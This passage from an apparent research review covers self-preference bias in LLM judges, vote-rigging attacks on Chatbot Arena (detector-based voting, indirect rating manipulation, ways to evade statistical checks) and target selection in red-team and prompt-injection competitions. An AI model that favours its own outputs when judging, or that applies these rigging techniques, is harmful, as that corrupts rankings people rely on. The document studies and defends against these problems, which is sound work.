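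Even that needn't be favoritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took questions the judge had got wrong and measured how often it chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and asked again:

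self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time and other models' wrong answers 37.6% of the time, so it was bad at judging these problems rather than biased toward its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B did favor its own wrong answers, choosing them 54.1% of the time and other models' 34.1%, but it had got only 20 of the problems wrong.

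Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these results depend on its judgments.

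Self-preference persisted in larger models, especially the Qwen2.5 series. The results were similar when the third model had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge's preference must have depended partly on the text itself, not just on believing the conclusion. This design can't show whether the judge recognized the text as its own or found it familiar. It could also understate the bias if the third model wrote much like the judge.

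Pombal and colleagues found a much larger effect in a newer model. They asked 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate for failing code from unrelated models. A fair judge would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8 and GPT-5 scored 20.

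GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and a ratio can be very large when mistakes are rare. A judge that passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20. Harder problems explain only some of the effect. When the researchers grouped the code by how hard the 12 judges found it to assess, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 on the two hardest groups and 7 on the next.

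Models repeating their own mistakes might explain more. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when checking the code, and so miss its own bugs more often than other models' bugs. Grouping problems by their difficulty for all 12 judges wouldn't remove this effect. On simpler checks, such as whether an answer avoids commas, most judges scored only slightly above 1, and the result was statistically significant for just two.

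Studies conflict on whether asking a judge to reason before its verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference in all the models tested. With their control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some models and made several Qwen models worse. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on the simple checks.

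### Recognition or familiarity

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) supports the explanation that AI judges favor familiar text. The judges favored low-perplexity answers (text they found more predictable) more than human raters did, whether or not one of the two answers was their own.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among related models. Judges gave each token of an answer from their own model family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family on the verdicts by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity caused 61% of the bias, because whatever makes a related model's text predictable might also make the judge think it is better.

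Pombal and colleagues found, by contrast, that self-preference correlated more with a judge's ability to recognize its own answers, and with length, than with perplexity. It was also stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria. This fits the recognition account, since Panickssery and colleagues' individual test had shown that recognition is easier with two texts to compare. But judges also have more room to apply their other preferences when choosing between two answers, which could explain the same difference.

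In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models without using any of their writing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a scale from 1 to 7, with no indication of who had made them.

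Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an extra 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections favorably too. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores for every criterion. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

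The models' selections differed enough that a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a given selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the judges didn't favor their own selections. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, since each judge's own choices should have felt familiar. But the models hadn't written any of the sentences, so a judge had no reason to find the wording of its own selections easier to predict. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of familiar prose, but it does suggest that when judges favor their own answers in ordinary tests, and quality doesn't explain it, the cause is mainly how the answers are written.

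A better test would vary how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its quality the same. Paraphrasing comes close, but it can hide the author and make the text less familiar to the judge at the same time.

### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Researchers can remove the need for recognition by telling the judge, truthfully or not, who wrote each text. Panickssery and colleagues tried this with their summaries. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Llama 2 showed no clear change, and neither did any of the models on the CNN/DailyMail articles.

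When judges see real company names, their views of rivals can look like self-preference. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, false labels shifted judges' preference shares by up to 50 percentage points and their more detailed quality ratings by up to 12. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging. Claude therefore seemed to favor itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but both may have been responding to the names' reputations.

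Chae and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using no names. They told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They used pairs of selections that the judge had rated about equally, and tried both labels on each selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its rating by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. Whether the judge had actually made the selection had no significant effect.

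All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own than to work labeled as another model's. Compared with its scores for unlabeled work, Claude Opus 4.7 scored work higher when it was labeled as its own but didn't score it lower when it was labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's but didn't raise them for work labeled as its own. Six judges raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, all rewritten into a common style, the "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

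These experiments establish that an AI judge's belief about who wrote a text can change its verdict on identical work. Whether this is also true of people is still uncertain. It is less clear how often an AI judge forms such a belief in a blind comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 can name the company behind nearly any text from the three biggest developers' models, but only when asked. A judge told to pick the better answer may never consider who wrote it.

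The effect of labels also seems to depend on their wording, since visible model names slightly reduced self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. The label "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, while a model name does so only if the judge can identify which model it is, which models sometimes get wrong.

None of these studies tested the models that led Arena's table in November 2026. The newest judge models, used in Chae and colleagues' experiments, were released in April.

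### Favoring relatives

A developer that won't let a model judge itself may still use another model from the same family as the judge. Awuni and colleagues measured the effect of this in four families of older open models. One model from each family compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. A different model from each family wrote the answers, so no judge saw its own.

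To separate bias from answer quality, the researchers took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from their own family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. A simpler measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, mostly reflected quality. By that measure the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none, but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The differences below come from unrounded figures.

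| Family whose answers were judged | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Yi judge gave its own family slightly less than half of its support, while the other judges gave Yi only 42.1%. Human verdicts didn't explain the bias, since the family effect was unchanged after accounting for the human choice in 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed.

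When the order changed, the judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which removes the position bias but also hides any favoritism in them.

The same method helps interpret Pombal and colleagues' results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against criteria written by people. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five AI judges and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 extra points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next most generous judge of those answers, gave them 1.9 extra points, so GPT-5 seems to have favored itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its own answers 1.5 extra points, but GPT-5 gave them 2.0, so Claude's extra points are not evidence that it favored itself.

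Family favoritism is harder to find in these figures. Pombal and colleagues note that Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model. The largest Gemma judge gave it 4.4 extra points, but a Qwen judge gave it 4.9. OpenAI's open model, GPT-oss-120B, underrated the company's GPT-5 by 2.0 points. A smaller check in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) also found no family bias. DeepSeek v3.2 scored answers 0.11 to 0.13 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, whether or not a DeepSeek model had written them.

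Company names are only a rough guide to which models are related. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers tended to match their own, even across companies and after accounting for accuracy. *CoEval* (2026) describes earlier research on "preference leakage", in which a judge inflates the scores of models related to it. Pombal and colleagues cite the same research as showing that these include models trained on the judge's output. A Claude judge might therefore favor Kimi K3, whose prose other models usually mistake for Claude's.

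### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing a single judge with several different models and pooling their scores, so that no one model's bias decides the result. Awuni and colleagues' figures give an idea of how much this helps. Averaged over the four families, a judge gave related models 55.1% of its support, instead of the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. If that judge alone compared two equally good models, the one related to it would rate about 36 points higher. If the votes of five judges were averaged and only one judge was related to a competitor, that competitor would get 51% and gain about 7 points, which is still as large as the gap at the top of Arena's table.

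Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different families on the simple instruction checks and used the majority verdict. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, but some remained. Choosing good judges helped more than choosing judges from many families.

A panel is less effective against errors that its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority answer of 100 people. To estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

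effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel got 72.0% of the questions right, and its best member got 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best member got 84.2% right and the panel got 77.7%.

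Kohli didn't measure self-preference. A panel can dilute that bias because each judge favors a different model. But if most judges like the same model's style, adding more judges won't correct the ranking.

The choice of judges also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues compared panels in which one judge was related to a competitor with a panel balanced across all four families, and the outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. *CoEval* tries to prevent this by drawing its judges from different companies so that their preferences cancel out. This works only if every competitor has a related judge on the panel and all the judges are about equally biased. A small developer with no model on the panel would be at a disadvantage against every company that had one. An organizer could avoid this by excluding each judge from comparisons involving its own company, although a judge might still favor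 another company's model that had learned to write like the judge.

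## How identification enables vote manipulation on leaderboards

Anyone who can identify a model's answers can vote for that model whenever it appears, regardless of the answers' quality. Loyal voters may do this occasionally without meaning any harm, while a manipulator does it deliberately and on a large scale, perhaps with software and many accounts. Several research teams have estimated how many such votes it would take to change Arena's rankings. They did this almost entirely by adding simulated votes to records of real ones, so their results show how fragile the rankings are but not how often anyone has tampered with them.

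### Moving a model up or down the table

The simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* started from 1,670,250 real votes on 129 models. Each simulated battle paired two models at random. If a detector flagged one as the target, the attacker voted for it to raise its rank or against it to lower its rank. Otherwise the attacker did nothing. The researchers assumed that the detector was right 95% of the time, in line with their tests on carefully chosen prompts.

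They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every battle the attacker starts, with or without a vote.

| Target | Move | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
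| Llama 13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took the most votes. The other exception, raising GPT-4o mini from fourth to third, may be a mistake in the published figures. They list 1,236 votes but only 24,000 interactions, and the model should have appeared in only about 370 of those.

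The attacker needs far more interactions than votes because the target rarely appears. With 129 models and two places in each battle, a given model turns up in 2 of every 129 battles, or about 1.6%. The number of interactions is roughly:

interactions = votes / (share of battles with the target × share of those the detector catches)

For Claude's climb from fifth to first, this gives 3,127 / (0.0155 × 0.95), or about 212,000, close to the simulated 206,000.

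The published vote counts seem to leave out votes cast on false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the battles without the target, the attacker would cast more than 10,000 misplaced votes during those 206,000 interactions. These votes would probably do the attacker little harm because they would be spread over many models. When the simulated attacker voted at random in every battle where the detector didn't find Claude, the same climb took slightly fewer interactions (192,000). But extra votes give the platform more evidence of odd behavior.

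A new model can be much easier to promote because Arena's policy allows it to show new and leading models more often than others. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site, voting for a tie every time so as not to favor any model (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). Two versions of Yi-Lightning, which came out two days later, each appeared in about a fifth of the battles. At that rate, an attacker could cast 3,127 votes for one of them in about 16,000 battles.

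A new model also has few real votes to dilute the false ones. If a model has N votes and wins a share w of them, then after k forced wins its win rate is:

new win rate = (w × N + k) / (N + k)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703 votes. If it had won half of them against equally strong opponents, 3,127 extra wins would raise its win rate to 53.1% and its rating by about 21 points. A model in that position would need extra wins equal to about 2% of its existing votes to gain 7 points, the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. GPT-4o was hard to push down because it had 77,509 votes, more than any other model in the top five.

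Llama 13B had only 2,443 votes and lost most of its battles, so a forced win usually replaced a loss. It could therefore climb 50 places at the bottom of the table with fewer than half the votes that Claude needed to climb four places at the top. Llama's climb took 1,304 votes. A perfect detector would have reduced that only slightly, to 1,246, while a detector that was right 90% of the time would have raised it to 1,383.

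### Using battles between other models

The attacker in that simulation ignores more than 98% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes in those battles can also change the target model's ranking, because Arena calculates all the ratings together.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratings that best fit the votes make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. For a target T, with ties left out:

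T's wins = n₁ × P(T beats opponent 1) + n₂ × P(T beats opponent 2) + …

Here n₁, n₂, … are the numbers of battles T has had against each opponent. Suppose someone votes for opponent 1 in a battle against another model, and opponent 1's rating rises. The formula then gives T a lower chance of beating opponent 1, so the right side of the equation shrinks. T's actual wins haven't changed, so T's rating has to rise until the two sides match again.

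For example, suppose T has played only model C and won half of their battles, and C has also won half of its battles against model D, so all three have the same rating. If an attacker then adds enough votes for C over D to raise C's win rate in that pairing to 60%, C moves 70 points above D. T's record against C is still even, so T also moves 70 points above D, without any new votes on its own answers. On a real leaderboard, T would have faced many opponents, so a vote for one of them would move T much less.

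Min and colleagues simulate an attacker who identifies both models in every battle and works out which vote would most help the target model. In one version, the attacker has the past votes and compares the target with the model ranked one place above it. In another, the attacker has only the public ratings and uses them to estimate each vote's effect.

The researchers tested both versions on about 1.7 million past votes, first assuming that the attacker always knew the models' names. The six target models started at around 92nd place on average. After 20,000 interactions, voting only in the target's own battles raised them by about 4 places, while voting in every battle raised them by about 10. Both versions of voting in every battle worked about equally well, so keeping past votes private would give Arena little protection.

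Min and colleagues call each of the 20,000 interactions a vote, which makes their method look more efficient than it is. An attacker who votes only when the target appears would cast about 310 votes in 20,000 battles. Their method, which votes in nearly all of them, gains 6 more places but takes up to 65 times as many votes. Because it needs fewer battles for the same gain, it would help an attacker most on a platform that limits how many battles a user can start, and less on one that examines the votes themselves.

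The method raised targets by 5 or 6 places even when they never appeared in a new battle. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, the average gain was still 4 to 6 places, compared with 2 for an attacker who voted only for the target and otherwise abstained.

A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 votes in English and a trained classifier that identified the correct model about 79% of the time. The attacker with access to past votes raised four targets by about 5 places on average, and the attacker with only public ratings raised them by about 3. Voting only for the target gained less than 2 places, even with perfect identification. The manipulation still gained about 4 places on average after the ratings were corrected for answer length. All these targets were older models from the middle or bottom of the table, so the results are weak evidence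 of how manipulation would affect a contest for first place.

### Voting against the leaders

*InterPol* tested a simpler way to use more battles. The attacker votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise votes against any of the three models that led the leaderboard at the start. This requires detectors for four models instead of one. The simulation used about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025.

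Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 45,800 interactions when the attacker voted only for o3. Voting against the three leaders as well reduced this to 22,200, but the number of votes rose from 1,618 to 3,066 because the attacker could vote in about one in 7 battles instead of one in 28. To reach second place, voting against the leaders as well reduced the interactions from 16,800 to 2,000. It also reduced the votes from 564 to 243, because votes against the leaders were more effective in that case than votes for o3.

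The researchers then compared detectors while keeping this strategy the same. The table shows how many interactions each target needed to reach first place.

| Target and starting rank | Detector using answer length | Detector using word counts | *InterPol* detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 5th | 26,400 | 22,200 | 22,200 |
| DeepSeek V3, 15th | 76,900 | 69,500 | 59,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 45th | 109,100 | 85,200 | 64,700 |

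For o3, the specialized detector had no advantage over word counts, and a detector that measured only answer length in characters needed just 19% more interactions. For Llama 4 Scout, the specialized detector needed 24% fewer interactions than word counts. The researchers suggest that useful battles are scarcer for low-ranked targets. But the simulation drew models evenly, so Llama 4 Scout should have appeared as often as o3. The detectors may instead have differed more in accuracy on the lower-ranked models.

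The results for o3 are discouraging for platforms. If a crude detector is nearly as useful as a sophisticated one, making models somewhat harder to recognize would do little to stop someone from promoting a model already near the top.

*InterPol* also reports that moving a model from fifth to first takes far fewer interactions than the 206,000 in the earlier simulation, even when the attacker votes only for the target. Its data had less than a tenth as many votes, and the target appeared more often. Arena now has more than 9 million text votes and hundreds of models, so neither figure is a good estimate for it. *InterPol* presents its counts as a way to compare strategies, not as estimates of what a real attack would require.

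### Careless votes

A ranking can also change when voters aren't trying to manipulate it. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of 55,000 votes with random choices to simulate bored visitors who click without reading. When 10% of the votes were random, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st.

Random votes, like equal numbers of loyal voters on each side, bring the ratings closer together but on average shouldn't change the order much. The large moves are probably due in large part to chance, since each of the 64 models in the data had only about 1,700 battles. Llama 2 13B fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%, which also looks like chance.

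Deliberate adversarial votes were more effective because they all pushed in the same direction. When they made up 10% of the votes, the three models rose by 4, 7 and 9 places.

A few well-placed votes can matter even more in a close contest. The Decoder reports that researchers could change the top-ranked model on one platform by removing 0.003% of the platform's votes. This shows how little evidence may separate two models at the top, but not how easy manipulation is, because an attacker can't delete other people's votes. The researchers advised platforms to check for outlying votes.

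Platforms can't easily filter out careless votes by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students to evaluate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, but they agreed little more than they would have by chance. A platform that removed unusual votes would therefore lose many honest ones, and an attacker could avoid detection by asking questions with no clear answer.

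### What the defenses cost

To compare defenses, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* adds up what an attacker would have to pay:

total cost = (accounts needed × cost per account) + (N × cost per action) + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions, which can be votes or interactions depending on what the platform limits. If each account may take m actions, the attacker needs N / m accounts, rounded up. On an undefended site, one account would be enough and each action would cost almost nothing, so the attacker would pay little more than the cost of the detector. The researchers put that cost at no more than $440, for collecting answers to 200 prompts at $2.20 each. Arena has always had some defenses, so this figure is a minimum for a hypothetical site, not an estimate for Arena.

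Requiring visitors to log in with an email address, a phone number or a social media account makes each extra account more expensive. Most honest users already have one of these. But some may leave, or ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, so the ranking would reflect a different group of people.

Requiring logins works best when each account's activity is limited. The 477,322 users in the study's data cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so a limit of 20 interactions per account would probably affect few of them. With that limit, an attacker would need 10,300 accounts to move a model from fifth to first. The limit would also restrict the most active honest voters, who have had the most practice at comparing answers.

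A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs, adds a cost to each action. Even at one cent per puzzle, 206,000 interactions would cost an extra $2,060. But a puzzle before every vote would annoy honest visitors and wouldn't stop someone who pays people to vote. Zhao and colleagues' program also got past the bot checks on the live site in 2024.

Arena could ignore or discount votes on prompts that someone has used before. An attacker who needed a separate detector for each prompt would then pay about $2.20 per interaction, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 of them. None of the other measures raises the cost as much, but attackers can avoid this increase by using newer detectors. *InterPol* and Min and colleagues' classifier both work on prompts they weren't trained on, and a developer can search its own records for a model's answers. The rule would also discount votes from ordinary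 visitors who happened to ask the same question.

Another approach looks for users whose votes don't resemble other people's. The platform estimates how often ordinary voters choose each model, then calculates how probable a user's whole series of votes would be if they voted the same way:

test score = −2 × ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the user's n votes, and a higher score means a more unusual voting pattern. The platform compares the score with those of simulated ordinary voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated scores are at least as high. Someone who always votes for the target is soon caught if they choose at random in other battles, but is much harder to catch if they follow the public ranking in those battles.

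Even if all 477,322 users were honest, this test would flag about 4,800 of them at a 1% threshold. A typical user casts only three or four votes, so the platform would also have little evidence against an attacker who used many accounts.

A platform could catch attackers who copy the public ranking by publishing slightly altered ratings. The researchers simulated this by adding random noise to each published rating. An attacker who followed these ratings would vote a little differently from ordinary people, and the platform, which knows the true ratings, could detect the difference over enough votes. More noise made attackers easier to catch but put more models in the wrong place on the public table, which is a serious drawback for a site whose main product is an accurate ranking.

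Min and colleagues tested some of these defenses against their own method. The statistical test caught one version, but when the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. The version that used only public ratings was already hard to detect. A much simpler rule was to suspend anyone who made the same choice 100 times in a row. This removed about 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent.

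They also tried discarding every vote for a model whose opponent had more than a 70% chance of winning according to the ratings, but their method still gained 6 or 7 places instead of about 10. Such a filter would also badly distort honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter would discard the quarter of votes that went the other way, and the stronger model would appear to win every time.

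### Arena's response and the incentive to cheat

The researchers behind the first simulation told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting and detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and another CAPTCHA service. In a statement included in the paper, Arena said in early 2025 that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Attempts may still have occurred, since the most successful ones would be the hardest to notice.

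At least one anonymous poster has since claimed to have manipulated the votes and profited from bets on the ranking. Arena replied that its defenses filter out such votes, but the public exchange didn't establish whether these votes had counted.

Arena publishes little about its current defenses. Its policy of April 30, 2026 explains how it selects and lists models but doesn't mention vote manipulation. An older page, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, is now marked as out of date. Secrecy makes sense because an attacker could stay below a published threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from putting current figures into the cost formula.

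Manipulating votes could bring a developer publicity or win a bettor money. A market described in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) paid out according to Arena's table, with about $4,000 listed for the favorite. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes another market, which will pay out according to which company tops Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026. Castle sells protection against bots, so it benefits when people worry about them, but the market's rules do give people outside the AI companies a reason to care who ranks first.

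Betting also gives a defense less time to work. A developer needs its model to stay near the top, so Arena can undo the damage by removing false votes later, but a gambler needs the false ranking to last only until the market settles. Castle gives the example of a song that briefly reached first place on Spotify's US chart in June 2026, which led a betting market to pay out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, too late to affect the payout. Nobody has shown that the streams came from someone who had bet on the song.

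## Whether recognition steers attackers in red-team competitions

Participants in red-team competitions usually choose which model to attack. Someone who recognized a model could spend extra time on it, avoid it, or start with a technique that had worked on the same company's earlier models. Any of these choices could change the model's attack success rate, even though the model was no easier or harder to break.

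Recognizing which company developed a model may be enough to steer attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyzed a competition with 22 models, found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Attackers also see text that can reveal which model wrote it, since detectors identify models very accurately from their replies to harmful requests.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that comparing models in such competitions can help people judge the risks of adopting them. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers can compare two success rates only if both accurately estimate comparable quantities. When participants choose their targets, each model may face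 different attackers using different attacks.

### How the choice of target changes a success rate

Suppose two models are equally robust. Skilled attackers succeed in 10% of their attempts against either one, and novices in 2%. A model's measured success rate then depends on q, the share of attempts that come from skilled attackers:

measured rate = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

If skilled attackers make 70% of the attempts on model A and 30% of those on model B, the measured rates are 7.6% and 4.4%. This can happen even if the same people attack both models. In the table, 50 skilled attackers and 100 novices all try both, but the skilled ones spend more of their time on A.

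| | Attempts by skilled attackers | Attempts by novices | Successes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7,000 | 3,000 | 760 | 7.6% |
| Model B | 3,000 | 7,000 | 440 | 4.4% |

Each model has 150 attackers and 10,000 attempts, so neither count reveals a problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that more data fills some gaps in red-team evidence but not others. More data wouldn't help here, because a longer competition with the same mix of attackers would give the same misleading rates.

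A reputation for resisting attacks can make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose skilled attackers and novices each make 5,000 attempts on a model, with 500 successes for the skilled attackers and 100 for the novices. The overall success rate is 6%. If the novices recognize the model and give up after half as many attempts, with 50 successes, the total becomes 550 successes in 7,500 attempts, and the rate rises to 7.3%.

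Competitions also report how many of the set tasks attackers achieved at least once against each model. This figure depends on how many attempts the attackers make. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. With 50 attempts, it would be about 40%.

### How competitions hide the models

At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, about 2,200 people attacked anonymized models from nine AI developers. Most of those interviewed for CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* noticed significant differences in the models' safeguards. NVIDIA's model had more protections, for example, and at least one model had few or none. These differences are clues to a model's identity, and organizers can't remove them because the competition tests those safeguards. CyberScoop expected the organizers' report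 to avoid comparing the companies' models, in which case uneven targeting would not have distorted a ranking. In a later DEF CON challenge, described in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants looked for flaws in a single language model, so they had no choice of target.

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a red-team competition on Gray Swan's platform. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which were code-named after stars and constellations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "Aldebaran" and GPT-4o was "Achernar" (Gray Swan, 2025). Everyone apparently saw the same names, so a participant who recognized Achernar as GPT-4o could have told the others.

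The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* warned that trying to identify or name the models could lead to disqualification. Gray Swan's weekly contest, *Proving Ground*, has the same rule. GSMA, the mobile industry association, disqualifies any submission to its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* that tries to identify the model's owner. Such rules may stop people from asking a model who made it, but they can't stop anyone from recognizing its style, and they give people who do recognize it a reason not to say so.

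The prizes in the 2025 challenge encouraged participants both to spread their effort across models and to concentrate on one. On the main leaderboard, each participant could score only once per task on each model, so they could score more by attacking every model. But the first person to complete all of a wave's tasks against one model won a $300 bonus, so someone who recognized a weak model could have attacked it first to try to win the bonus.

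*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition with stronger anonymization. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

Each participant saw the models under a different set of random names, listed alphabetically. The first model on the list was the default, which made the default effectively random. People who never change the default are probably the more casual participants, so if everyone had seen the same list, the first model would have received most of their weak attempts and looked more robust than it was. Different names also prevent participants from pooling their guesses about which model is behind each name.

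Random names don't change how a model writes or behaves, however, and there were other clues. Three of the models couldn't process images, so they were unavailable for tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. GPT-5.1 was added partway through. A participant who noticed which names were missing or new could have narrowed down which model each name stood for.

### Where attackers spent their effort

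In the 2025 challenge, the most robust models generally attracted the most attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 118,905 attempts, of which 1.61% succeeded, while Llama 3.1 405B received 57,382, of which 5.89% succeeded. The correlation between attempts and success rate was −0.82, excluding two models that joined late.

This could have happened without recognition, because participants had little reason to repeat a task they had completed against a weak model but kept trying against robust ones. The five leading participants each finished with 924 successes, exactly 44 tasks on 21 models. They had apparently completed every task against all but one of the models, so they can't have avoided many targets, though they may have spent far more attempts on some than on others.

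Timing can also affect a success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had weeks of practice, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

In the 2026 competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues think these differences reflect the models rather than uneven attention from attackers. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of people attacking a model did not clearly correlate with the attack success rate. The models' ranking also stayed largely the same throughout the competition.

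This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Head counts are also a poor measure of effort, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, averaging roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. One of these 50 people could have made two-fifths of the 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and still counted as only one attacker. The stable order is also inconclusive, since skilled attackers could have favored the same models throughout.

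A few people's choices could therefore have mattered a great deal. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of nearly identical successful ones. Together, those attacks worked on nine models and 21 of the 41 tasks. Dziemian and colleagues link sudden increases in successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of reusable attacks like these.

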